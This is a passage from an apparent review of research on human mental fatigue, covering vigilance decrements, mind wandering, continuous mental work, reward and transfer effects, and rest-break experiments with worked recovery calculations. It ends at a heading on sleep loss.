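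Recent experiments at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave conflicting results on whether sensitivity falls over time. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, showed 56 people a stream of images and asked them to respond when one stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Sensitivity (d′) fell over time and the criterion rose. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, instead asked people to call every image short or long. The criterion rose again, but d′ did not change significantly.

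In the 2025 version, observers gave no response when they judged an image to be short, so researchers could not distinguish that judgment from daydreaming. The 2026 experiment required an answer every time, which let researchers count failures to answer separately. These failures became more common, but they did not drive the change in the criterion. Uncounted lapses are therefore a plausible source of the sensitivity loss in 2025. They are not the only possible source, because the 2026 experiment also used longer images that differed by a smaller proportion. Both reports are conference abstracts.

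### Lapses and mind wandering

Lapses can have many causes, including noise in the room, a few seconds of sleep, and thoughts about something else. Psychologists call the last of these mind wandering and usually measure it by interrupting people to ask what they were attending to.

Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tracked attention and performance in 310 students during a ten-minute online task. The students saw digits one at a time and pressed the spacebar for every digit except 3. At 15 points the task paused and they rated their attention from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). The average rating started at about 1.4 and rose by about 0.19 in each third of the task. Accuracy fell, and response times became more erratic.

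Students whose minds wandered increasingly also lost accuracy faster, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two trends. The researchers measured accuracy with A′, which changes in caution can distort, but d′ and simple accuracy on the digit 3 gave consistent results. The correlation does not show whether people do worse because their minds wander or their minds wander because they are already struggling with the task.

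Students who said they were more motivated or interested showed a smaller rise in mind wandering, and their response times became erratic more slowly, but their accuracy did not decline any less. Motivation could matter for two reasons. People may gradually lose the control that keeps their thoughts on the task, or they may keep that control but direct it elsewhere because the task offers so little reward. Schwartzman and colleagues note that their results fit both explanations. The second may describe boredom better than fatigue, and pressing a spacebar for ten minutes is much more likely to cause boredom than exhaustion.

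The physiological evidence leaves a similar doubt. Fraulini and colleagues cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. They interpret this as a sign that mental resources are running out. But an observer who had stopped trying would presumably also need less blood flow.

### Learning how rare signals are

Observers who do not know how often to expect a signal have to estimate the rate as they go. In 1955 James Deese proposed that they keep a kind of running average of past events and use it to predict what comes next. People often start out expecting more signals than there are, perhaps because an experimenter has just told them to look for some. As the watch goes on, they learn the true rate and report signals less often.

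Angus Craig applied this idea to the decrement in 1978. He compared the number of signals observers reported with the number that had appeared, so 14 reports for 10 signals gives a ratio of 1.4. Craig proposed that observers adjust until the ratio is close to 1, a habit called probability matching. Suppose an observer's 14 reports are 9 real signals and 5 false alarms, and half an hour later they make 10 reports, 8 of them correct. Their hit rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, but they make fewer mistakes overall, and their estimate of how common signals are has changed.

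Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this pattern. Observers at first overestimated how often signals occurred, then moved towards a ratio of one report per signal, and this shift contributed substantially to their growing caution. The same learning may explain why people who lapse become less likely to guess yes. It would also help explain why sonar operators given extra artificial targets showed no decrement, since signals never became as rare for them as for the control group.

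A drop in detections over time on task is not fatigue if it comes from learning. The observer is adapting to the task, and rest would not be expected to reverse that learning. Fraulini and colleagues add that Craig himself regarded probability matching as a by-product of poor training. Experimenters can therefore reduce its influence by letting people practise at the true signal rate before the watch begins.

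Learning probably doesn't explain all of the growing caution. A half-hour break restored detections in the clock test, although a break teaches the observer nothing about how common signals are. At a 1961 symposium, Broadbent said he strongly suspected that changes in the criterion caused both the decline during a watch and the recovery after a rest. If he was right, rest removes some of the caution that builds up during a watch, and that part could be fatigue under the working definition. To separate this effect from learning, an experimenter would have to measure the criterion before and after a break in people who already knew how often signals would come.

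## Hours of continuous mental work in the laboratory

A watchkeeper has almost nothing to do between signals, so a decline on watch may come as much from monotony as from work. Experiments with arithmetic, memory tasks and aptitude tests keep people busy the whole time. They also let the investigator time an answer on every item, while a watch provides one only when a signal appears. Many of these experiments let people work at their own pace, so someone who tires can slow down and still get the answers right.

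### Arai's twelve-hour days

Tsuru Arai, a Japanese student of the psychologist Edward Thorndike at Columbia University, carried out the most extreme of these experiments on herself. For four days in a row, she multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers in her head for twelve hours a day without rest or food, and noted how long each problem took. She reported the results in her doctoral thesis, *Mental fatigue* (1912).

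According to Kano's *Pioneering Studies on the Human Work and Fatigue in the 1920's* (1980), Arai thought that the usual half-hour or hour-long experiments were too short to produce fatigue, and that their single-digit additions were too easy. She also preferred to time the mental task itself, which was multiplication, because a change in something else, such as the sense of touch, was only indirect evidence of mental fatigue.

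Arai's fastest problem took 4 minutes 10 seconds and her slowest 17 minutes 10 seconds. Kano plotted her times from the fourth day, when they were most regular. She completed 67 problems that day, about one every 11 minutes. Her average time over groups of five problems rose in a nearly straight line and levelled off from about the 40th problem. Her times for single problems began to scatter much earlier, between the 20th and the 30th. Kano considers this scatter an important sign of fatigue and believes Arai did not notice it.

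After ten hours Arai found it hard to go on at all, although by then her average time had stopped rising. But she was the investigator as well as the participant, knew what she expected to find, and was hungry by the evening. Huxtable, White and McCartor (1945), in *A re-performance and re-interpretation of the Arai experiment in mental fatigue*, repeated the experiment with three people, so the evidence on work this long and hard still comes from very few participants.

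Kano also describes a gentler experiment from 1917, in which the Japanese psychologist Chiwa had seven students add groups of four one-digit numbers for an hour and recorded the time of every sum. For the first 40 to 45 minutes the times became shorter and more alike, and after that they became longer and more varied. Chiwa attributed the growing regularity to practice and the later irregularity to fatigue, and Kano credits him with being the first to treat irregular work as a sign of fatigue. Measuring the spread of the times helps because practice can hide fatigue in the average, and the spread may start to grow before the average changes much. A growing spread does not rule out boredom, which could also make people work irregularly.

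### Bills's blocks

In 1931 the American psychologist Arthur Bills reported that people doing simple, continuous tasks, such as naming colours or adding, stalled every so often. He called a pause a block if it lasted at least twice as long as the person's average response. People had about three blocks a minute. Practice made blocks fewer and shorter, while fatigue made them more frequent and longer. Errors tended to occur near blocks.

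Between blocks, people answered in bursts, which became more pronounced with fatigue. Average speed can therefore stay almost the same even when the blocks get worse. The invented figures below show how this could happen for someone naming colours.

| | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per minute | 3 | 5 |
| Average length of a block | 2.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
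| Time spent in blocks, per minute | 7.5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Average time for each other response | 0.92 seconds | 0.85 seconds |
| Responses per minute | 60 | 58 |

Time spent in blocks has doubled, but output has fallen by only 3% because the person answers faster between blocks. Without that extra speed, output would have fallen by 10%, to about 54 responses a minute.

Bills regarded blocks as involuntary rests and suggested they might explain why continuous mental work lowers efficiency so little. Kano describes later research, much of it in West Germany, on the short pauses workers take of their own accord, which investigators treated as both a sign of fatigue and a partial remedy.

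A block resembles a lapse in a watchkeeping task, but the consequences differ. Someone adding columns of figures at their own pace loses two or three seconds and then carries on, while a radar operator who stalls for as long may miss a blip. The same change in a person could therefore produce a visible decrement in watchkeeping and almost none in self-paced work.

### Ability, satisfaction and longer tests

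Thorndike concluded that hours of mental work reduce people's ability to do it much less than they reduce their willingness. In a 1917 experiment, described on a University of Arizona data page, he tried to measure the change in willingness directly. Five people graded papers for four hours without a break, and every 20 minutes they rated how satisfying or tolerable the work was, from 0 (extreme distaste) to 10 (extreme pleasure). Five people are too few to establish a general rule, and a low rating could mean that grading papers is tedious. But Thorndike had recognised that investigators need to track the work and the worker's attitude to it separately.

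A much larger experiment found that the two curves can move in opposite directions. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) had 239 first-year university students each sit three versions of the SAT, the American university admissions test, lasting three and a half, four and a half, and five and a half hours. They varied the order of the lengths and of the test forms across students so that practice and differences in difficulty would not favour any one length.

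Students reported more fatigue the longer they had been working, but their average scores were higher on the two longer tests than on the shortest one. Personality, interests and motivation predicted students' reported fatigue better than test length did, even for the ratings they gave before a session began.

The scores do not prove that the students were as capable in the sixth hour as in the first. They are compared as averages of whole sessions, and a longer session includes more time after the student has warmed up. Students who felt themselves tiring may also have tried harder, as the bookkeeper in the first section did. During a long test some people rush, some ease off and some do both, and an average can hide all of this.

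As in Poffenberger's experiment, people's ratings of their fatigue did not match how well they performed. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* offers a way to understand this mismatch by distinguishing the effort people invest in a task from the effort they perceive. Both usually rise when a task becomes more difficult, but in studies of fatigue, the task can feel harder while the person puts less effort into it.

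### Offering a reward late in the session

If tired people do worse because they put in less effort, a good enough reason to try harder should improve their performance. Jesper Hopstaken and colleagues tested this in 2015 with the n-back task, in which people see a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Over about two hours, performance, pupil size and an electrical response of the brain all declined. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the brain response is larger when people attend to a stimulus. The researchers then increased the reward for doing well, and all three measures rose again, although nobody had rested.

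The part of the loss that participants recovered when offered money cannot have been a loss of ability. In this respect they resemble the weightlifter Muscio described. But the result does not show why they had cut their effort. They may have been bored, or the same effort may have come to feel more taxing after two hours of work.

A rise after a reward is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the same reward raises the scores of rested people. If it adds five points to anyone's score, fresh or tired, a gain of five points at the end of the session would not be evidence about fatigue, while a gain of twelve would mean that the reward had reversed some of the decline. A reward offered late can also come with the prospect of finishing, which was one of May Smith's complaints.

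Experiments that varied the reward throughout the session have produced conflicting results. In 2019 Mega Herlambang, Niels Taatgen and Fokie Cnossen alternated paid and unpaid blocks of a long working-memory task. Performance held up in the paid blocks and declined in the unpaid ones, which supports Hopstaken's interpretation. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity* (2015), Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues had people solve Sudoku puzzles for two hours and tested their working memory, offering different amounts of money. Fatigue rose and performance worsened, and money did not make up for the loss. The participants' pupils and skin still responded to larger rewards as strongly as at the start, so they evidently still cared about the money. Gergelyfi and colleagues concluded that mental work had reduced participants' efficiency rather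 than their motivation.

*Reward boosts cognitive control during working memory maintenance* provides more ambiguous evidence. People's pupils were smaller in the second half of the trials, whatever the reward, while their recall stayed the same. Recall errors grew only on low-reward trials, and that increase was marginal and appeared only in a follow-up analysis. It would fit with people saving effort when the reward is low, but it is too weak to settle whether they do.

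Both groups may be partly right. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* describes people who repeatedly chose between working for a reward and resting. A model of their choices needed two kinds of fatigue, one that built up with effort and cleared with short rests, and another that built up and did not clear during the session. When either was high, people valued working less and chose to rest more often, especially when the work was hard and the reward small. The work was physical, so the model may not carry over unchanged to mental effort. But it would explain why a larger reward can bring tired people back to a task and why the same reward motivates them less as the session goes on.

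### From one task to the next

Researchers have looked for transfer of fatigue between tasks for about a century. Kano describes a 1923 experiment in which the Japanese researcher Terasawa tired one sense or set of muscles and measured others. His seven participants, all fellow researchers, listened to continuous noise for 70 to 90 minutes, read out six-digit numbers, or exercised their trunk muscles. Terasawa then tested their hearing and their eyes' ability to focus, and found that the effects spread in proportion to how tired the participants were.

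Many later experiments found that fatigue carried over to a second task even when performance on the first did not decline. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, one group did taxing mental work, including the n-back task, for 60 to 90 minutes, while a control group watched relaxing videos. The working group kept performing well but reported increasing fatigue and said that each block took a great deal of effort. Both groups made choices about money before and after. The tired participants' willingness to take risks did not change on average, but their second set of choices was less consistent with their first. According to the paper, experiments of this kind show carry-over to a second task more reliably than a decline on the first.

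That reliability may be partly an illusion. Researchers often judge whether they have induced fatigue by whether performance on the second task declines, which is the kind of circular reasoning Muscio objected to. Experiments that find no transfer may also be less likely to be published.

Research on "ego depletion" is a reason for caution on both points. The theory held that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. *Task Related Effort Electrodermal Activity as an Indicator of Boredom* describes the usual test. One group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easy version, and both then do the same second task. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task.

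Early studies repeatedly found this effect, but large replications did not. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The two groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is consistent with no effect. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen "depleted" participant would do worse than a randomly chosen control participant about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the first task made no difference.

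The replications tested tasks that lasted minutes, so a whole day of hard work could still affect later tasks. They also show how easily a field can accumulate positive results for an effect that is tiny or absent. Recent writers have mostly abandoned the idea of a resource that runs out. They describe the decline after effortful tasks as mental fatigue, in which the brain networks that control behaviour become less efficient and effort feels greater.

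Research on exercise after mental work has a similar weakness. In 2023 Darías Holgado and colleagues combined the published experiments and found that mental work impaired physical performance by about half a standard deviation on average. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to between about a third of a standard deviation and almost nothing, depending on the method. Most of the studies were also too small to detect the effect reliably. The reviews of endurance exercise in the first section draw on much the same research, so their findings deserve less confidence than so many studies would normally justify.

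### Choices at the end of a working day

Two experiments in Paris extended the work from minutes to a full day. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, had people do memory and task-switching exercises for more than six hours. At intervals, the participants chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. People who did hard versions increasingly preferred the smaller, earlier sum, while those who did easy versions or spent the time at leisure did not.

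Brain scans at the start, middle and end of the day linked this change to weaker activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that both the exercises and the choices rely on. The location suggests an effect on one function that had been used heavily all day, rather than general drowsiness.

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, looked for a chemical cause of mental fatigue. They gave 40 volunteers either hard or easy tasks over about six and a half hours at the laboratory. Only the hard-task group came to favour options that were quicker and took less effort. By the end of the day, that group also had more glutamate, a chemical nerve cells use to signal, in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers did not see the same increase in their comparison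 area, a visual region at the back of the brain.

The researchers propose that glutamate builds up during hard mental work and that the brain responds by making the region harder to keep using. The experiment shows that glutamate levels and choices changed in the same group, but not that one change caused the other.

Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out* reports that both groups felt about equally exhausted, although their choices differed. This is nearly the reverse of the SAT result, where students felt increasingly fatigued while their performance held up. Six hours in a laboratory are tedious for everyone, and both groups got equally far from their last night's sleep. The groups differed in the difficulty of their work, so neither the length of the day nor the feeling of exhaustion can account for the difference in their choices.

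These are the best transfer experiments on a full day's work, but there are only two, and Mathias Pessiglione worked on both. The change in choices also differs from that in the shorter experiment on economic decisions, where people's choices became less consistent but did not shift in any particular direction. A larger experiment by an independent group would help establish which kind of change a long day produces.

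### Signs that recur and signs that do not

Average accuracy is the least dependable sign of long mental work. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* reports that participants kept up both speed and accuracy on the 32-minute memory task whose effect on arm movements was described in the first section, although earlier studies with the same task had found that accuracy fell. In a 2013 experiment by Shigihara and colleagues, people held their performance for 30 minutes on a difficult version of the n-back task but declined on an easy one. The researchers suggested that dull work makes people sleepy, while a challenge increases their motivation. If so, accuracy may be more likely to drop when the work is less demanding.

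Performance over a day is not uniform either. Kano describes a study from the 1920s in which Narasaki gave schoolchildren five minutes of addition at 25-minute intervals for seven hours. Narasaki found 12 different patterns and no standard curve.

Slowing is more consistent, at least over several hours. Arai slowed considerably, and so did the participants in *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, who spent about two and a half hours judging rotated figures and holding back responses to some of them. They first became faster and more accurate as they learned the task, then slower and less accurate. Comparing only their first and last scores would therefore underestimate the decline from their best performance.

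Performance tends to become irregular before it declines. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on health at work, describes a scale of fatigue in which people at first compensate fully. Their performance varies more and the work takes more effort, but the results are as good as before. Slips and a feeling of fatigue come next, followed by a fall in efficiency. The findings from Chiwa's sums, Arai's multiplications and Bills's blocks fit this order, although none of those investigators measured every stage.

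Growing reluctance is the most consistent sign. It appears in ratings of fatigue and in the choices people make after a hard day, and it fits Thorndike's interest in how satisfying people find their work. It is also the hardest sign to distinguish from an effect of boredom. The daylong experiments address this by giving a second group easier work that is just as long and repetitive. Most studies of long mental work lack this control.

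## Rest-break experiments: how much performance returns, and for how long

By the working definition, rest relieves mental fatigue, so evidence of fatigue should include recovery after rest as well as decline over a long session. Experiments test for recovery by having people stop, rest for between a few seconds and half an hour, and start again.

### Early experiments with breaks

Mackworth had some participants in his clock test do two half-hour watches with a half-hour break between them. Shalev reports that their detections recovered fully. Mackworth also found that people could improve without resting. One group did the two-hour watch while waiting for instructions by telephone. Having to wait made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after an hour, when the call came and encouraged them to try harder.

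According to *The vigilance decrement*, feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The interruption may therefore have mattered more than the advice. A half-hour break also interrupts the task, and that interruption could explain the recovery after it.

Varying the length of a break helps to show whether people need rest or only an interruption. If an interruption is enough, a short break should work about as well as a long one, but if people need rest, a longer break should help more. In McCormack's 1958 experiment, an interruption after 40 minutes of watching made people respond faster, and longer interruptions helped more.

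Jenkins's experiment of the same year suggests that very short pauses can also help if they come often. In one group, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. The pauses took up about a tenth of the session, compared with a third in Mackworth's rest condition. They may have prevented fatigue from building up, while Mackworth's single long break reversed a decline that had already happened.

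The American army tested breaks of intermediate length at Fort Bliss, Texas. In Bergum and Lehr's (1963) *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, National Guard trainees watched a circle of 20 lamps that lit up one after another. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. Twenty men watched for 90 minutes without a break, and another 20 watched for the same total time but left the booth for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours. The men with breaks detected signals at a high, almost constant rate, while the others' detections dropped markedly and stayed low. The result was similar when signals came at six an hour instead of 24, although each man then had only three signals to detect per half hour.

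Rest was one of the three most effective measures in Bergum and Lehr's 14 experiments. The others were supervision by an officer and pairing men who could discuss the signals as they watched. Neither gives the observer any rest, though a pair has two chances to catch each signal. Bergum and Lehr thought their results strongly supported a motivational explanation of vigilance. The rest experiments are compatible with fatigue, but they don't show that the men without breaks became less able to see the lamps.

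### A formula for recovery

To compare experiments, it helps to express recovery as a share of what was lost:

R = (after − end) / (start − end)

Here "start" is performance at the beginning of the session, "end" is performance just before the break, and "after" is performance just after it. Suppose an observer detects 85% of signals at the start, 70% at the end and 82% after the break. The loss is 15 points and the gain is 12, so R = 12/15 = 0.8. R is 1 if the person recovers completely and 0 if the break makes no difference. The formula also works for reaction times, because slowing before the break and speeding up after it make both the top and the bottom of the fraction negative, and the signs cancel.

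R is unreliable for a single person and more useful for group averages. Someone who detects 70% of signals on average will score below 62% or above 78% in about a third of 30-signal blocks. These chance differences are as large as many of the declines researchers want to measure.

Even for a group, R compares performance after the break with performance before it, not with what would have happened without a break. To make that second comparison, the investigator also needs a group that keeps working. In the invented figures below, three groups watch for 30 minutes, then two rest for ten minutes while the third keeps watching.

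| Group | Start | After 30 minutes | When the break ends | 15 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 85% | 70% | 66% | 65% |
| Break with a lasting benefit | 85% | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| Break with a brief benefit | 85% | 70% | 82% | 67% |

Both groups that rested regained 12 points, giving an R of 0.8. But the group that carried on lost another four points during the break, so the break's full effect was 16 points. Without it, the rested groups would presumably have ended 19 points below their starting level, so the break undid or prevented 84% of the loss (16/19).

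The comparison is complicated because the group without a break has also done ten more minutes of work. An investigator can instead compare the groups after equal amounts of work, as Bergum and Lehr did, but then the rested group finishes later in the day.

The last column shows why the slope after the break matters. One group falls six points in the next 15 minutes, while the other falls 15, as much as it lost in the whole first half hour. The second group returned to a good score without regaining the ability to maintain it. A test given immediately after the break would miss this difference.

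Schumann and colleagues criticize the many studies that compare only the average performance of the two groups. They consider this comparison uninterpretable because an average does not show when the groups began to differ, or whether they differed from the beginning. They recommend examining how steeply each group's performance declines, how people perform just before and just after a break, and whether a late break helps more than an early one.

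### Rest or a change of task

If people's performance declines because they are bored with a task or habituated to it, doing something else for a while should help as much as resting. An experiment by Ariga and Lleras (2011), *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, suggested that an even smaller change would be enough. People had to remember some digits while they did a visual vigilance task. Performance declined steeply in those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not in those who occasionally had to recall them during the task.

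Ariga and Lleras proposed that people habituate to a task's goal, much as they stop noticing a constant sound. In their account, switching briefly to the digits suspended the goal, and returning to the vigilance task renewed it. This explanation does not rely on tiredness, since the people who switched did at least as much mental work as the others.

The result did not hold up well in later tests at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) gave 498 people a visual vigilance task. Some switched briefly to another task, some received cues unrelated to the content of the task, and others had neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by about the same amount in every group. In a Bayesian analysis, they found substantial evidence that the switches and cues made no difference.

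*Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement* (Ross, Russell and Helton, 2014) compared goal switches with rest breaks in a line-length judgment task. Goal switches did not slow the decline in performance. The first rest break reversed it, but the second did not. People who had rest breaks also reported less effort and time pressure. The result for the second break conflicts with Bergum and Lehr's finding that men who had two breaks kept up their performance throughout.

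*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) is the largest comparison of rest with other activities. Small ovals appeared on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and people pressed a key when an oval was slightly farther than usual from the centre. After two short blocks, the 266 students in the first experiment spent about a minute and three-quarters resting, continuing the same task, or watching for a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds, before returning to the ovals for another test. Sensitivity, measured with A′, rose by 0.016 after rest and fell by about 0.025 in the other two groups. Responses slowed in all three groups, by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 after continuous work.

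The second experiment had 521 students, longer blocks and two more tasks. In one, students saw four letters and then judged whether a fifth letter was one of them. In the other, they judged whether a circle marked the position of a dot they had just seen. The table gives the change from the block before the interruption to the block after it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Activity during the interruption | People | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
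|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | +0.053 (0.034 to 0.072) | −12 ms (−22 to −2) |
| Memory for letters | 96 | +0.024 (−0.001 to 0.049) | +4 ms (−14 to 21) |
| Watching for a letter | 95 | +0.004 (−0.019 to 0.027) | +25 ms (11 to 39) |
| Memory for positions | 91 | −0.011 (−0.035 to 0.013) | +18 ms (6 to 31) |
| Same task without a break | 109 | −0.043 (−0.065 to −0.020) | +41 ms (25 to 57) |

Performance on both measures was best after rest and worst after continuous work. Helton and Russell argue that if the decline came only from boredom with the ovals, a memory task should have relieved it at least as well as sitting in front of a countdown. They concede, however, that people may have enjoyed daydreaming during the rest.

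The recovery formula gives very different values for the two measures. Across all five groups, A′ averaged 0.900 in the first block and response time averaged 505 milliseconds. With these as starting values, the rested group's R is about 1.3 for sensitivity and 0.23 for speed. The speed value understates the benefit of rest because the students who kept working became slower still. Compared with them, rest undid or prevented a little over half of the slowing. By either comparison, people regained their accuracy sooner than their speed, and an investigator who measured only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

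Helton and Russell also conclude that each kind of mental work uses its own resources, and that a task allows more recovery the less it uses the tired resources. Memory for letters shares least with watching the ovals, so they predicted that it would rank second for recovery, after rest, and it did on both measures. They point out that five conditions can fall in 120 orders and that only two were consistent with their theory, so the probability of a match by chance alone is about 0.017.

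That probability overstates the support for their theory, because nearly any account of the decline would put rest first and continuous work last. With those two places fixed, the remaining conditions can fall in only six orders. Two of these fit the theory, so a match would occur by chance one time in three. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge, and A′ can shift merely because people become more or less willing to respond (see the section on sensitivity). The experiments clearly show that rest is better than more work, but they provide much weaker evidence about which resources rest restores.

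### Breaks in self-paced work

When people answer continuously, practice can hide both the decline and the recovery. Steinborn and Huestegge (2016), in *A Walk Down the Lane Gives Wings to Your Brain*, gave 67 people 900 sums to check, such as 4 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 12. One group worked straight through, while the other had three-minute breaks after 300 and 600 sums, spending one walking outdoors and the other watching an educational video.

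Both groups became faster over the session, so they had no decline to recover from and R would be meaningless. The rested group was not significantly faster over the session as a whole, but its advantage grew as the session went on, and more for hard sums than for easy ones. People also answered faster in the 100 sums after each break than in the 100 before it. Walking and watching the video worked about equally well.

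This is good evidence that mental work impaired performance and that practice hid the impairment. It also illustrates Schumann and colleagues' complaint about simple averages, since breaks would have seemed to do nothing in the overall comparison.

Bills's blocks, the long pauses that interrupt continuous work, may explain how breaks help. In a 1963 experiment by Bertelson and Joffe, people pressed one of four keys in response to digits for about 30 minutes. Their responses slowed and their errors increased just before a block, and both improved suddenly after it. This looks like recovery within a few seconds and supports Bills's view that blocks are involuntary rests. In 1970 Sanders and Hoogenboom found that planned breaks made people faster on average by reducing their slowest responses, while their fastest stayed the same.

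Steinborn and Huestegge found that rest shortened typical responses as well as very slow ones, by roughly 20 milliseconds for easy sums and 200 for hard ones. Breaks must therefore do more than prevent blocks.

### How long a break should last

Researchers disagree on how long a "micro-break" can be. Schumann and colleagues use the term for pauses of less than three minutes, while Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, use it for pauses of up to ten minutes. Their meta-analysis covers 22 groups of participants (2,335 people) and analyzes feelings and performance separately. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the break helped.

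| Outcome | Studies | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigour | 9 | 913 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Fatigue | 9 | 803 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Performance | 15 | 1,132 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |

People felt somewhat more energetic and less tired after a break, but the average gain in performance was small and could be zero. The estimated effect varied by type of work, from −0.09 (close to none) for mentally demanding tasks to 0.38 for creative tasks and 0.56 for clerical tasks, though the clerical figure comes from only two studies.

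These results do not prove that feelings recover while performance does not. Most studies of vigour and fatigue used workplace tasks and most studies of performance used laboratory tests, so the two sets of figures describe different people doing different work. Participants also reported their vigour and fatigue in questionnaires, knowing whether they had had a break. In about half of the studies the control group also had some kind of break, which may have made the effects look smaller than they are. Albulescu and colleagues rated only four of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias.

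They did find that longer breaks improved performance more, by about 0.07 standard deviations for each extra minute, and suggested that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very demanding work. But this result comes from comparing different studies. The shortest breaks, of eight to ten seconds, came from laboratory memory tests, while the ten-minute breaks in the performance analysis were exercise sessions for office and call-centre workers. The work, the participants and the break activity therefore varied along with the length of the break.

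Helton and Russell's students regained their sensitivity in under two minutes, but they had been working for less than four minutes. Recovery time may depend on how long someone has worked, so no single break length is likely to be best in every case. Schumann and colleagues say that researchers have debated the best length since the early studies, and that after too long a break, the "restart costs" of settling back into the task can outweigh the benefit of resting.

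Performance can also get worse after a long break. In the "post-lunch dip", people do worse after their midday meal than before it, especially if the meal is large or rich in carbohydrates. Some of the dip may reflect the time of day, because a small drop can occur in the early afternoon even without food. Workplace studies of long breaks can rarely separate the effects of food and time of day from those of rest. Other long breaks are also hard to interpret, because a night's sleep relieves sleepiness as well as fatigue, and a break before a school test may include food and play.

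What people do during the break also matters. Schumann and colleagues do not count waiting as rest if the person must stay ready to respond. Helton and Russell make the same point about breaks of unknown length, since a person who does not know when the task will resume has to keep watching for it. They therefore showed resting participants how much time remained. But researchers who only tell people to rest have little control over whether those people daydream, worry about the task or plan their evening.

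### How long the benefit lasts

Many experiments test people only once, straight after a break, so there is less evidence of how long the benefit lasts than that breaks help at all. In Helton and Russell's 2015 experiments, the final block lasted less than two minutes. Bergum and Lehr provide better evidence, because the men they tested maintained their detections for 30 minutes after each ten-minute break.

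Studies of reported fatigue have followed people for longer after a break. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a study in which breaks during a university lecture lowered students' fatigue and raised their vigour for at least 20 minutes. In another study, office workers felt less tired during the hour after a short break they had chosen to take. Surgeons who took several short breaks in a three-hour operation reported less fatigue afterwards than colleagues who took none. The office workers' result is harder to interpret, because people who choose when to stop may do so when the work is about to get easier. All three results are about how people felt, which often doesn't match how well they perform.

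### What changes in the decision after a break

A break could help people judge more accurately, or it could make them more careful. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*. For about half an hour, 45 students saw digits one at a time and pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, one group watched a three-minute landscape film, another did a Stroop task, which requires ignoring distracting information, and the third continued the digit task.

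Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to the responses, which treats each decision as evidence building up to one of two limits, one for pressing the key and one for holding back. The "drift rate" is how fast evidence accumulates, and the "boundary separation" is how much evidence the person needs before deciding. A lower drift rate resembles a loss of sensitivity. A wider boundary means the person trades speed for accuracy, which differs from the reluctance to report a signal that c measures.

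On the digit 3, where people had to hold back a response, the drift rate fell by 0.60 in the group without a break and 0.43 in the Stroop group, but only 0.07 in the group that watched the film. The Stroop group instead widened its boundary. Both interruptions preserved accuracy, apparently because people who rested kept processing the digits well, while those who switched tasks compensated by being more careful. Rest and a change of task would have looked equally restorative from accuracy alone.

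Each group had only 13 to 17 people. Neither the rested group's advantage in accuracy nor the Stroop group's extra caution was statistically significant in a direct comparison with the group that had no break. The interruptions also did not prevent mind wandering, since all three groups, when asked at intervals, reported being off task more often as the session went on. The benefit appeared mainly when people said they were concentrating, so a break may improve people's attention while they are on task without keeping them on task longer.

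### What a recovery curve can show

A recovery curve plots performance after a rest against the length of the rest. A decline alone could result from almost any lasting change, including losing interest or learning that signals are rare. Recovery after a rest makes those explanations less likely, because rest should not reverse such changes.

If performance rises steadily with longer rest, the person probably needed time to recover. If five seconds work as well as ten minutes, an interruption was probably enough, as with Mackworth's telephone call. To distinguish these cases properly, an experimenter would have to give different groups breaks of different lengths, including no break, after the same amount of the same work. McCormack varied the length of the interruption, but most later experiments have used only one length.

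A second curve for people who spend the same time on a different but equally demanding task would help separate fatigue from boredom and habituation, because only general mental fatigue should persist after the switch. Helton and Russell's results come closest to this comparison, and their finding that rest helped more than any alternative task is the best evidence from these experiments that more than boredom is involved.

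Recovery cannot settle the dispute between the two families of theory, because both predict that performance will decline with work and return with rest.

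## Sleep loss and recovery sleep

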